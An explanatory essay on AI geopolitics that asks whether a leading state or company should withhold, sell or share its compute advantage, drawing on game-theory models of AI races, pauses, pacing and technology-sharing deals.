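# Should a leading AI power share its compute advantage or keep it?

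## What a compute advantage is and what a leader can do with it

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) depends on computing power, or compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones, and the US government limits sales of advanced chips to China partly to preserve that gap. The state or company with the most capable AI is the leader, and its closest rival is the follower (some authors call them the frontrunner and the laggard). The leader's compute advantage is the ratio of its usable compute to the follower's.

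People who study AI risk disagree about what a leader should do with such an advantage. Many of them fear a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop them, and they expect two rivals in a hurry to skimp on the precautions that might prevent it. An agreement to slow down would ease the pressure to rush, but it is unclear whether a leader is more likely to get one by keeping its chips or by giving some away. The leader could also stop its own AI development without an agreement while it is still ahead.

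### What the chips do

AI developers use compute in three ways. They first run research experiments, in which they train smaller trial models, test new ideas and generate artificial training data. They then do a final training run, which produces the model they release. After release, they use compute to answer users' requests, which the industry calls inference.

Final training runs account for a small part of AI companies' spending on compute, though they get most of the attention. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, roughly a tenth of it on final runs. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate that final runs took 23 and 12 percent of research compute spending. Serving users, known as inference, is another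 large expense. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference.

These proportions matter for rivalry because a follower may be able to skip the experiments. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from publications, rumours or the leader's own products can reach the same point for much less. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in their figures and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, so the idea remains plausible but untested.

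For questions of safety, it is more useful to divide the stock of compute by how it is used. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause, separates inference, research that raises capability, and research that makes models less likely to do harm. All three use the same chips, so a developer can slow the growth of capability without switching anything off, by moving chips from capability research to serving users or to safety work. There is a lot of room to do this. The AI company Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, although, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out, the estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

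### Why chips are easier to withhold than ideas

An algorithm or a trained model can be copied without the owner losing it, but a chip can only be in one place. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base their case for regulating AI through its hardware on this difference in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power, so outsiders can find them. Officials can measure the computing capacity and withhold it. Few companies can make the chips, and TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

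Estimates of how much compute each company has are still rough. Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Its estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million because Google does not disclose how it splits its chips between its AI laboratory and the rest of its business. An inspector with access to the data centers would get a more accurate count, but a rival's intelligence service might not.

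Followers can gain capability even when a leader withholds its compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that a developer cut off from hardware at home can rent data-centre capacity in another country. A follower can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, a practice known as distillation, without obtaining any of the leader's chips. Distillation is a form of diffusion, the general name for progress that a follower draws from the leader's ideas, models or secrets.

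### Two kinds of lead and two kinds of race

A lead in compute is expressed as a ratio, while a lead in capability is usually expressed in months. The raw lead is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Converting a compute lead into a capability lead is imprecise. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, associates the current American compute advantage of about ten to one with a lead of about eight months, while an earlier essay on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, equated the same ratio with one to two years. The conversion is difficult partly because compute has diminishing returns. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* stresses that ten times the compute gives much less than ten times the performance. The lead shrinks further as the leader's advances spread to the follower.

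The two leads can also change independently. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a follower six months behind has a catch-up time of 12 months, meaning it needs that long to reach a leader that has stopped. It takes longer than six months because the follower gets less and less from the leader as the gap closes and has to rely on its own slower research. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, its catch-up time falls to 4.4 months, though its raw lag is still six months. Catch-up time is the figure that matters to a leader considering a pause.

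In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A country's total compute is a poor measure of what its best project has, because many firms share it. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This is why the AI Futures Project could credit America with five times China's compute but a lead of only three to six months. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* treats compute concentrated in a single project as decisive, and a government that pools its national supply could make up much of the difference.

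Governments and companies also have different options. A government can ban chip exports and sign treaties. A company can slow its own work, but a domestic competitor may then replace it at the frontier (the highest level of capability any developer has reached), leaving the country's position almost unchanged. Competition between countries also affects competition between companies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a close contest with China would push firms to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic competes with Chinese firms to sell AI models and has a commercial interest in that view, but the mechanism is credible.

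### Keeping, sharing and spending

The leader's first option is to keep its advantage by refusing to sell the best chips and the machines that make them, and by guarding its models against theft and distillation. IFP supports this option, arguing that a longer lead gives the leader more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead. On the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler disagrees and writes that a cooperative pause needs trust, so anyone who wants one should be wary of hostile steps, especially on AI.

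A leader can share compute in several ways. It can sell chips, but a sale is hard to undo, and the buyer decides how to use them. If it rents out access instead, it keeps the machines and can end the contract. The two sides could also agree to a treaty that fixes each side's capacity under inspection, or put their chips into one joint project, a possibility that Sastry and colleagues list among the uses of compute policy. The most cautious option is to give the follower access to finished models but no hardware. The follower then gets much of the benefit of AI without the means to build the next system, although it could use any answer it receives for distillation. Where chips are scarce, a sale reduces the leader's compute as well as adding to the follower's because, as IFP notes, each chip that goes to China is one that American organisations cannot use. If a leader with 100 units sells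 30 to a follower with 10, it ends with 70 against 40, and its tenfold advantage shrinks to less than twofold.

The third option is to use the lead to slow down. A pause stops research that raises capability, though safety research and ordinary use may continue. Pacing only slows the growth of capability. In IFP's conditional version, regulators would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and steer the resources of any developer that crosses one towards users, new applications or safety. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare for pacing through international coordination. The essay *America First* raises the question of whether the United States is far enough ahead to do it alone.

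A leader can combine these options, and most serious proposals do. It might keep its chips now so that it can pause later, or offer chips in exchange for a pause on both sides. But a lead does little for safety if the leader never uses it. IFP writes that American companies "could" shift compute from automated research to safety if their lead were secure. Much of the case for keeping the advantage depends on whether they would.

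### The dilemma in numbers

Suppose country A has 100 units of compute and country B has 10, and B would need 18 months to catch up if A stopped. The two discuss a treaty under which both would pause. Inspectors would take six months to discover a breakout, meaning a secret return to capability research, and A would need three more months to restart its own programme. A is therefore safe as long as B's catch-up time is longer than nine months, and 18 months leaves a wide margin. But if the treaty collapsed, B would face a stronger rival for those 18 months. B will sign only if it could catch up within eight months, so it refuses and races.

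If A now sells B 30 units, B's catch-up time falls to four months. B is then ready to sign, but A no longer is, because B could cheat and catch up five months before A had its programme running again. No other division of the chips would work either, because A insists on a catch-up time of more than nine months and B on one of no more than eight. Better inspection would solve the problem, because if inspectors could find a breakout in four months, A would need a catch-up time of only seven. Any division that put B's catch-up time between seven and eight months would then suit both.

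All these figures are invented, and B's eight months is the most open to dispute. A follower that is far behind might race harder, or it might conclude that it cannot win and accept whatever terms it can get. Goldstein and Salib write in Lawfare that second place looks frightening because a war against an opponent with unassailable AI-powered forces could mean annihilation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the worry that laggards cut corners, though players in a game are a weak guide to governments. Astral Codex Ten rejects the conclusion that America should therefore keep its lead small, arguing that China will build its own chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips, so selling to it gives up the lead for nothing.

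Opinions are similarly split on narrow leads. Anthropic expects close competition to reduce caution. Goldstein and Salib, in another Lawfare essay, argue that two closely matched countries have reason to race less.

### Two games

Much of this disagreement is about which of two simple games the rivals are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 3.2 and leaves its rival with 0.6. Racing is therefore the better choice whether the rival pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6). Trust doesn't help, because even a government that is certain its rival will pause prefers to race. An agreement can hold only if something changes the payoffs, such as inspections that catch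 cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

In a coordination game, also called a trust dilemma, each side will hold back if it trusts the other to. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, has this form, since even the winner risks war, loss of control and the ruin of its own political system. They assign each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race; if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then both stable outcomes, and fear of the other side is the only reason to race. With these payoffs, a government should hold back whenever it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so even mediocre inspections would be enough. That result depends heavily on the payoff of 10, since lowering it to 3 raises the required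 chance to one in two.

Which game applies depends largely on how dangerous the players think the technology is. In the race experiment's payoffs, two players who always choose the safe option expect 59 points each. Two who never choose it each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so restraint is better for both only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent. Below that, there is no dilemma because both do better by racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise find that the same two states can move from a race to a coordination game as they come to see loss of control as worse relative to the winner's advantage, which is how much better it is to win than to lose to a rival that stays safe.

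This difference affects whether the leader should share its chips. In a prisoner's dilemma, sharing makes the follower better able to cheat without making it want to cheat any less, but in a coordination game it might persuade the follower that the leader does not intend to race.

### What could settle the question

Formal models can establish that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and they are good at showing which assumption it depends on most, but they cannot supply the values. Gan says that no evidence guides the figures for how much a country values survival and strategic control. Measurements of the compute gap are more reliable for the ratio between the leader's compute and a rival's than for how many months ahead that ratio puts the leader, and they cannot show how a government would react to either. The record of US chip controls is more useful for studying reactions because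 it covers periods when the leader withheld chips and periods when it sold them, but so much else in AI was changing that it is hard to tell what the controls caused.

In older cases, especially nuclear weapons, leaders considered sharing or stopping when the stakes were high. There are few such cases, and the technologies differ from AI in ways that may matter. Draft agreements show how specialists would divide the chips and check compliance, but they don't show that any government would sign. Other evidence comes from what leading developers and governments say about pausing and what they do. A leader can promise to slow down later while giving up almost nothing today, so its actions are stronger evidence than its statements.

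## Models of when a leader pauses on its own

Three game-theory models describe when a leader may have reason to slow down even if its rivals have promised nothing in return. In the oldest, the leader's caution depends mainly on how far ahead it is. A model from May 2026 includes the possibility that losing control of AI is worse than losing the race. In one from September 2026, both sides can speed up, slow down and react to each other over time. In the first two models, a cautious leader keeps building AI but takes more precautions, which is closer to pacing than to a full stop.

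### How large a lead buys caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

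Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which leaves it with that same chance of a good outcome. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity. Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader takes as much care as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake, so it sets s at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ exceeds e.

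The lead is measured as a fraction of the speed a leader would lose by taking full precautions, so a leader that is 0.3 ahead could take 30 percent of them and still draw level with a rival that took none. If the rival is a bitter enemy (e = 1), that leader accepts a 70 percent risk of disaster. With the same lead, the risk falls to 40 percent when e is 0.5, and the leader takes every precaution when e is 0.3 or less.

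Reducing enmity therefore helps as much as lengthening the lead, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing so through trust-building, shared discoveries and joint projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a promise by AI developers to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner pledges half, and its rivals value the chosen causes as much as winning, the effective enmity halves. If they consider the donations half as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls by only a third.

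Knowing more about teams' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues model two bitter enemies whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 2. Their formulas give a disaster risk of zero when neither team knows any capability, even its own, 33 percent when each knows only its own, and 42 percent when both capabilities are public. A team that knows no capabilities gains little by cutting safety, because a small cut rarely changes who wins and always makes its own victory more dangerous. When capabilities are public, teams that are almost level have a strong reason to cut safety.

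That finding depends on the higher score winning with certainty. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to include luck. It finds that making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when small leads nearly always decide the race. In other races, public knowledge lowers the risk, because rivals who learn they are far apart slow down more than rivals who learn they are close speed up. A few months' lead in AI might well be decisive if AI systems take over AI research, but much less so if progress stays gradual, so the theory doesn't show whether secrecy is safer in general.

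### Four outcomes between two states

None of the teams in that model ever considers a disaster worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues remove the limit. Their two states compete for superintelligence, and four quantities determine what each does:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's overall advantage, including compute, research progress and the size of its economy.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing to a safe rival costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
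- The cost of losing control, C, uses the value of a safe victory as its unit. If C is 3, losing control is three times as bad as winning safely is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the more capable side wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but somebody always wins in their formulas, so it works more like luck.

Each state either races or pauses. Pausing here means developing with maximum precautions, so a pausing state can still win. Winning carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the state raced and no risk if it paused. The 15 percent figure is a judgement based on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome. A state that races against a pausing rival gains 0.15, measured on the same scale as the capability gap.

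The combinations of choices produce four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause because the danger outweighs anything they could gain. In Preemption, both race, even if they expect it to end badly, because each fears the other's victory more. In Trust, they are in a coordination game, and each will pause if the other does. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

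Which world the states are in depends on thresholds for C. Each state has two of them, and both depend on q, the rival's chance of winning when the two make the same choice. For the follower, q is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), and for the leader it is the remainder. Writing s for the 0.85 chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and B for (1 − s)/σ, the appendix gives:

- A state pauses if its rival pauses when C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × q − 1.
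- A state pauses even if its rival races when C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × q − 1.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these are about 5.18q − 1 and 19.73q − 1. The table applies them to two states that are almost level and to two that are far apart.

| | Near parity (Δ = 0.02) | Wide gap (Δ = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | 55% | 95% |
| Leader pauses if the follower pauses | C ≥ 1.33 | always |
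| Leader pauses even if the follower races | C ≥ 7.88 | always |
| Follower pauses if the leader pauses | C ≥ 1.85 | C ≥ 3.93 |
| Follower pauses even if the leader races | C ≥ 9.85 | C ≥ 17.79 |

If both states consider losing control exactly as bad as a safe victory is good, C is 1. Near parity, C is below every threshold, so both race. With the wide gap, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races. The leader is willing to pause because it still has an 82 percent chance of winning. The overall risk of catastrophe falls from 15 percent to under 3 percent, since only a victory by the follower is now dangerous.

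A wide gap is not always better. If C is 3, two states near parity are in the Trust world, where both could pause and remove the risk altogether, provided each believed the other would. With a wide gap, the follower still races. A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing, which makes it hard to persuade both with one policy on compute.

The other two quantities matter as much as the gap. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the near-parity states with C at 1 barely move from Preemption into Trust. Doubling σ to 0.2 has the same effect, because a state that cuts corners is then less confident of overtaking its rival. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see C as higher, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. Those are signs of growing concern, but they don't show whether a given government's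 C is nearer to 1 or to 3, which determines the outcome in this example.

It is also doubtful that a follower would keep racing when it is very far behind. In the wide-gap case it does so because, with W at 1, a safe defeat is worth nothing to it, so even a slim chance of victory justifies the risk. With W at 0.2, the same follower would pause alongside the leader, however little it feared losing control. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe in which knowledge grows over time, a follower with little hope of winning does not use the risky technology. A hostile follower that is behind but still within reach does gamble, and the danger falls if it catches up. A moderate lead can therefore be more dangerous in this model than either a very large lead or none.

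The laggards who cut corners in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* behaved like this gambling follower. Participants also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. States in the model of Roussel and colleagues cannot do this because they choose only once.

### Racing ahead and then waiting

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) include the chance of disaster in their model, in response to a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace the frontier. They have profit-seeking firms in mind but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a steady speed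 g that is slower than racing. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which disasters strike, called the hazard, can increase with the distance above the threshold.

A firm's profits grow by a proportion α for each unit of its own capability and shrink by a smaller proportion β for each unit of its rival's. These incentives can support what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing profile, in which the follower always races. The leader chooses in advance a distance above the threshold, possibly zero, races to that point, and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up with them, they advance together at speed g with no further risk.

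A leader that pauses gives up its lead because it expects the follower to stop racing once it catches up. Without that expectation, pausing may not be worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the leader starts slightly ahead, exactly on the threshold, and the rival will never slow down. Pacing until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396 to the leader, while racing at once is worth 0.3448. The leader therefore does better by not pausing, though only by about 1.5 percent.

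It can also be too late for a firm to choose a pause. A firm already far above the threshold keeps racing, unlike one that has stayed near it, because its existing systems would remain dangerous throughout a long wait and it would lose years of growth.

#### The three hazard regions

For example, suppose the discount rate r is 0.10 a year, α − β is 0.05, g is 0.5, and the hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Two firms that start level on the threshold and pace together forever each receive 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 13.3, times their current annual profit. If both race forever, they each receive 1/(r − (α − β) + λ), or 1/(0.05 + λ), times that profit. Racing is therefore better if the hazard is below 0.025 a year, and pacing is better if it is above. At a hazard of 0.01, racing is worth 16.7 times current annual profit, and at 0.03 it is worth 12.5 times.

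That comparison only shows which joint outcome the firms would prefer. Whether either outcome can last is a question about equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither firm could gain by departing on its own. The main theorem gives two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. The first is again 0.025. The second requires a value for α itself, and if α is 0.08 and β is 0.03, it comes to 0.04. The three regions are then:

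- **Below 0.025:** Both firms race. They cannot keep up permanent pacing from a level start, because either one would do better by racing whatever the other did.
- **From 0.025 to 0.04:** Both racing and pacing are equilibria. Each firm paces if it expects the other to follow the pacing profile, and races if it expects a race.
- **Above 0.04:** Pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. A leader on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

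A leader slows down without counting on its rival only in the top region, and even there the theorem guarantees only a brief slowdown. In the middle region, a leader can pause without a signed agreement, but it needs a shared understanding with its rival. That region's width is (1 − g)β, so it grows with the harm that each firm's progress does to the other. If α were 0.20 and β 0.15, the lower cutoff would stay at 0.025 and the upper one would rise to 0.10, so the range of hazards in which the outcome depends on expectations would be five times as wide.

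When the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, the theorem replaces it with a single "effective hazard" that gives racing the same value. Faster safety progress, greater patience and higher risk all favour pacing. However, if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, the bad equilibrium in which both firms race still exists for some parameter values, even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

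Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found a similar three-way division using a different model, in which developers copy whichever strategies have succeeded. If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, unsafe development is better for the group when the risk of disaster is below 33 percent, and safe behaviour spreads on its own when the risk is above 78 percent. In between, everyone would be better off if developers behaved safely, but unsafe behaviour prevails. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about their middle region because the firms in their model watch each other and adjust. The two papers' percentages are not comparable, since Han's apply to a whole race and Fudenberg and Koh's to a single year.

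#### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how far the leader has got. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. The capability becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only when it is deployed. A firm can therefore race in secret for the length of the lag and keep the extra lead after its rival finds out. Pacing fails with any lag if the hazard is low, and works with any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. If the hazard is in between and never rises as high as the upper cutoff, pacing works only up to a maximum lag, beyond which a firm does better by racing in secret.

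In the numerical example, with α at 0.08, the longest workable lag is about 11 months if the hazard is 0.026, a little over five years if it is 0.03 and almost 14 years if it is 0.035. These figures assume slow, ordinary business growth. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, the lags would be a tenth as long, so five years would become about six months. A leader that is barely willing to pace needs to see its rival's work almost as it happens. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators in the companies as one way to shorten the lag.

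This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowing about rivals' progress is dangerous, but the players can use that knowledge differently in the two cases. In a single-move race, learning that a rival is close gives a team another reason to cut corners. In a continuing race, the same information lets each side punish a secret sprint, which makes sprinting less attractive. The continuing race fits AI better, at least as long as no single breakthrough ends the competition.

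### More than two players

A leading country usually contains several leading companies. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams that are bitter enemies to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent when all capabilities are public and range from 0 to 2. With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer in capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race towards human-level AI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. They also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves spending from safety to speed. By that logic, a country that spreads its chips over many laboratories may be less able to pause, even if its total lead over a foreign rival stays the same.

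An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), has another encouraging result. It models firms that cannot restart once they stop and that create danger only by advancing the frontier. If each firm sees immediately when another stops, no equilibrium takes the frontier past the point where a firm would no longer find more capability worth the added risk if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. The same reasoning extends to any number of firms. They don't necessarily stop early, because the frontier always goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it, and usually somewhat further.

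Most of these models also assume that the danger depends only on the winner or the most advanced firm. A careless follower with a weaker system might also cause a disaster, and a leader's pause would not prevent it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser has more influence on safety. Roussel and colleagues accept that a state that loses the race might still build its own superintelligence, but they leave this out of their model.

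### Unknown risks and different beliefs

In all three models the players know how dangerous racing is, but real leaders do not, and their doubt may push them towards racing. In the numerical example, a firm that knows the hazard is 0.03 does clearly better by pacing (13.3 against 12.5). A firm that thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.05 has the same average estimate of the danger, but it has to average the payoffs, not the hazards. Racing is worth 16.7 in the first case and 10 in the second, for an average of 13.3. This equals the value of pacing, so the firm no longer prefers to pace.

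This happens because a firm in the model loses only its future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. A government that cares about its citizens' survival should have a lower cutoff than a company, and might treat uncertainty as a reason for caution.

Safety research done during a pause also does not automatically make the world safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an improvement in safety can tempt states to deploy more powerful and riskier versions of the technology, which can raise the total danger at first. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the danger.

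Disagreement about the risk can also discourage a pause. Suppose the leader puts the hazard at 0.05 and the follower puts it at 0.01. The leader would like to pause until they are level and then pace, but the follower would want to race once level. If the leader knows this, it would be giving up its lead for only a short-term reduction in risk. Bringing the two sides' estimates closer together might therefore do more to encourage a pause than raising the leader's estimate alone.

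Rivals may also distrust each other's judgement. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm suspects that the other may never stop, and needs time to detect whether it has. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. When trust is intermediate, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster strikes. Faster detection can do harm in this intermediate case, because it encourages each firm, including any leader, to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

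### From capability to compute

These three models start from capability, but a government controls chips. The difference matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model because both firms have the same top speed, so a follower six months behind catches up in exactly six months if the leader stops. In Gan's scenario, a follower with less compute needed 12 months. A leader with a compute advantage could therefore pause for longer than in Fudenberg and Koh's model before its rival drew level, which would leave more time for safety to catch up.

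In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model a contest in which each player buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A player's chance of winning is its share of total performance. They find that making compute cheap enough for one player alone can bring the probability of a safe outcome arbitrarily close to 1, because that player can win comfortably and put the rest of its compute into safety. But a small subsidy may increase the danger if safety becomes much harder to achieve as performance rises, because the player then puts its modest advantage into performance.

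Jensen and colleagues find that helping a player that is far more worried about safety than its rivals usually makes the outcome safer, but helping one that is only somewhat more worried often makes it less safe. So a country can't justify keeping its chips merely by being a little more worried about safety than its rival.

Their formula for the chance of winning has the same shape as the one Roussel and colleagues use, which allows a rough conversion. If performance grows with the square root of compute, as in one of Jensen and colleagues' examples, and both sides devote the same share of their chips to it, a leader with ten times the compute has 3.2 times the performance and a 76 percent chance of winning. With σ at 0.1, that corresponds to a capability gap of about 0.12, less than the 0.15 a follower gains by cutting corners. If W and C are both 1, the result is still a race.

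The leader in this example would pause regardless of what the follower did only if its chance of winning were about 90 percent, which would take nearly 80 times the follower's compute. If performance grew in direct proportion to compute, nine times would be enough. If performance followed the square root of compute but σ were 0.2, five times would be enough. IFP reports an American advantage of about ten to one, which lies within this range. Under the same model, the United States could therefore race or pause, depending on σ and how performance scales with compute, neither of which anyone has measured for superintelligence.

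## Models and arguments for sharing with rivals

In the models above, a leader could choose only its own speed and level of care. *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), also lets the leader share some of its discoveries with the follower if the follower stays out of the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which provides help with civilian nuclear power to countries that have given up nuclear weapons. Writers on deterrence make a separate case for sharing, arguing that a follower facing permanent inferiority may attack before the leader finishes.

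### A deal to keep the follower out

In Stafford and Trager's model, two states accumulate AI discoveries, and the leader starts some number ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which reduces its payoff by 1. Research yields a discovery with a fixed probability. It can also cause a failure, such as an accident, which reduces both states' payoffs by the same amount, whoever caused it. Any discovery that moves the frontier may turn out to be "transformative AI", and nobody knows in advance which one. That discovery ends the race, after which the winner gains a fixed amount every period and the loser loses a fixed amount.

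Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. The states split the benefit of discoveries they both have, and the leader keeps the whole benefit of any that only it has. At the end of each period, the leader can give the follower as many of its extra discoveries as it likes. These carry no risk of failure for the follower because the leader has already made the mistakes.

Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something new, it gives the follower something older, so the gap stays constant. If the leader ever fails to share, or the follower does any research, the deal ends for good and both race. The follower gains a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

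This is a narrower kind of safety than a pause would bring. The leader continues at full speed, and the model assumes the breakthrough always benefits whoever reaches it, which excludes the risk that the winner loses control of it. Stafford and Trager expect that removing the second racer would reduce the pressure to cut corners, but they do not model spending on safety.

### Why the gap has to be right

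In Stafford and Trager's main example, research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery each period, and each frontier discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth −4. Each state that does research adds 0.25 to both states' expected losses from accidents. The states discount the future by 5 percent per period, so a permanent gain of 1 per period is worth 20 when it begins.

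Each period, a follower that accepts the deal loses 0.25 to the leader's accidents. It also has a 36 percent chance of receiving a discovery worth 9 (half of 0.9, times 20) and a 4 percent chance of losing 80 because the leader wins. Its expected payoff after discounting is −0.212 per period. Dividing by 0.088, which accounts for discounting and the chance that the race ends, gives a total of −2.4. The value of rejecting the deal and racing depends on the gap between the two, because a close follower has a good chance of overtaking the leader.

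The leader is most tempted to cheat just after making a discovery, when it can either share or keep everything. The table compares the options, leaving out the benefits of discoveries the states already have.

| Follower's gap | Follower accepts | Follower races | Leader shares | Leader keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | −2.4 | 1.7 | 46.2 | 42.9 | Follower refuses |
| 2 discoveries | −2.4 | −4.7 | 46.2 | 45.3 | Deal holds |
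| 3 discoveries | −2.4 | −8.2 | 46.2 | 46.7 | Leader refuses |

Stafford and Trager describe a Goldilocks effect, in which both sides prefer sharing to racing when the leader is two discoveries ahead. A follower only one discovery behind would rather try to win, and a leader three ahead has too little to fear from a race to keep sharing. Even at a gap of two, the leader prefers sharing by less than 2 percent.

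The effect appears only when ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable. With the other numbers unchanged, a distant follower would give up without any deal if a discovery were worth less than about 0.33 per period. Between 0.33 and 0.5, the leader would share no matter how far ahead it was, to avoid the follower's accidents. Above 0.5, a large gap prevents a deal, and if discoveries are valuable enough, there is no deal at any gap.

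Whether the deal holds also depends on the penalty for losing. If the penalty were 1 per period instead of 4, the follower would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader never would. If it were 40, the deal would hold only at gaps of five and six. In that case, a leader that narrowed the gap to two to calm its rival would give the follower a reason to race.

The right gap would be hard to target in practice because nobody measures AI progress in units of discovery. Stafford and Trager suggest that a real agreement could require the leader to hand over all its research up to a set date, or to disclose specific milestones on a schedule.

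### Cheating and cash

The deal can survive without inspectors. In one extension of the model, the follower can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. But it can't make much use of its discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose the research. The follower is therefore better off not cheating if the breakthrough is probably far off, or if accidents are likely or severe. In a second extension, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the two agree that it will hand one over at fixed intervals. This deal may collapse even if the leader is honest, because it may have nothing new to give when a discovery is due, but it is still an equilibrium for some parameter values.

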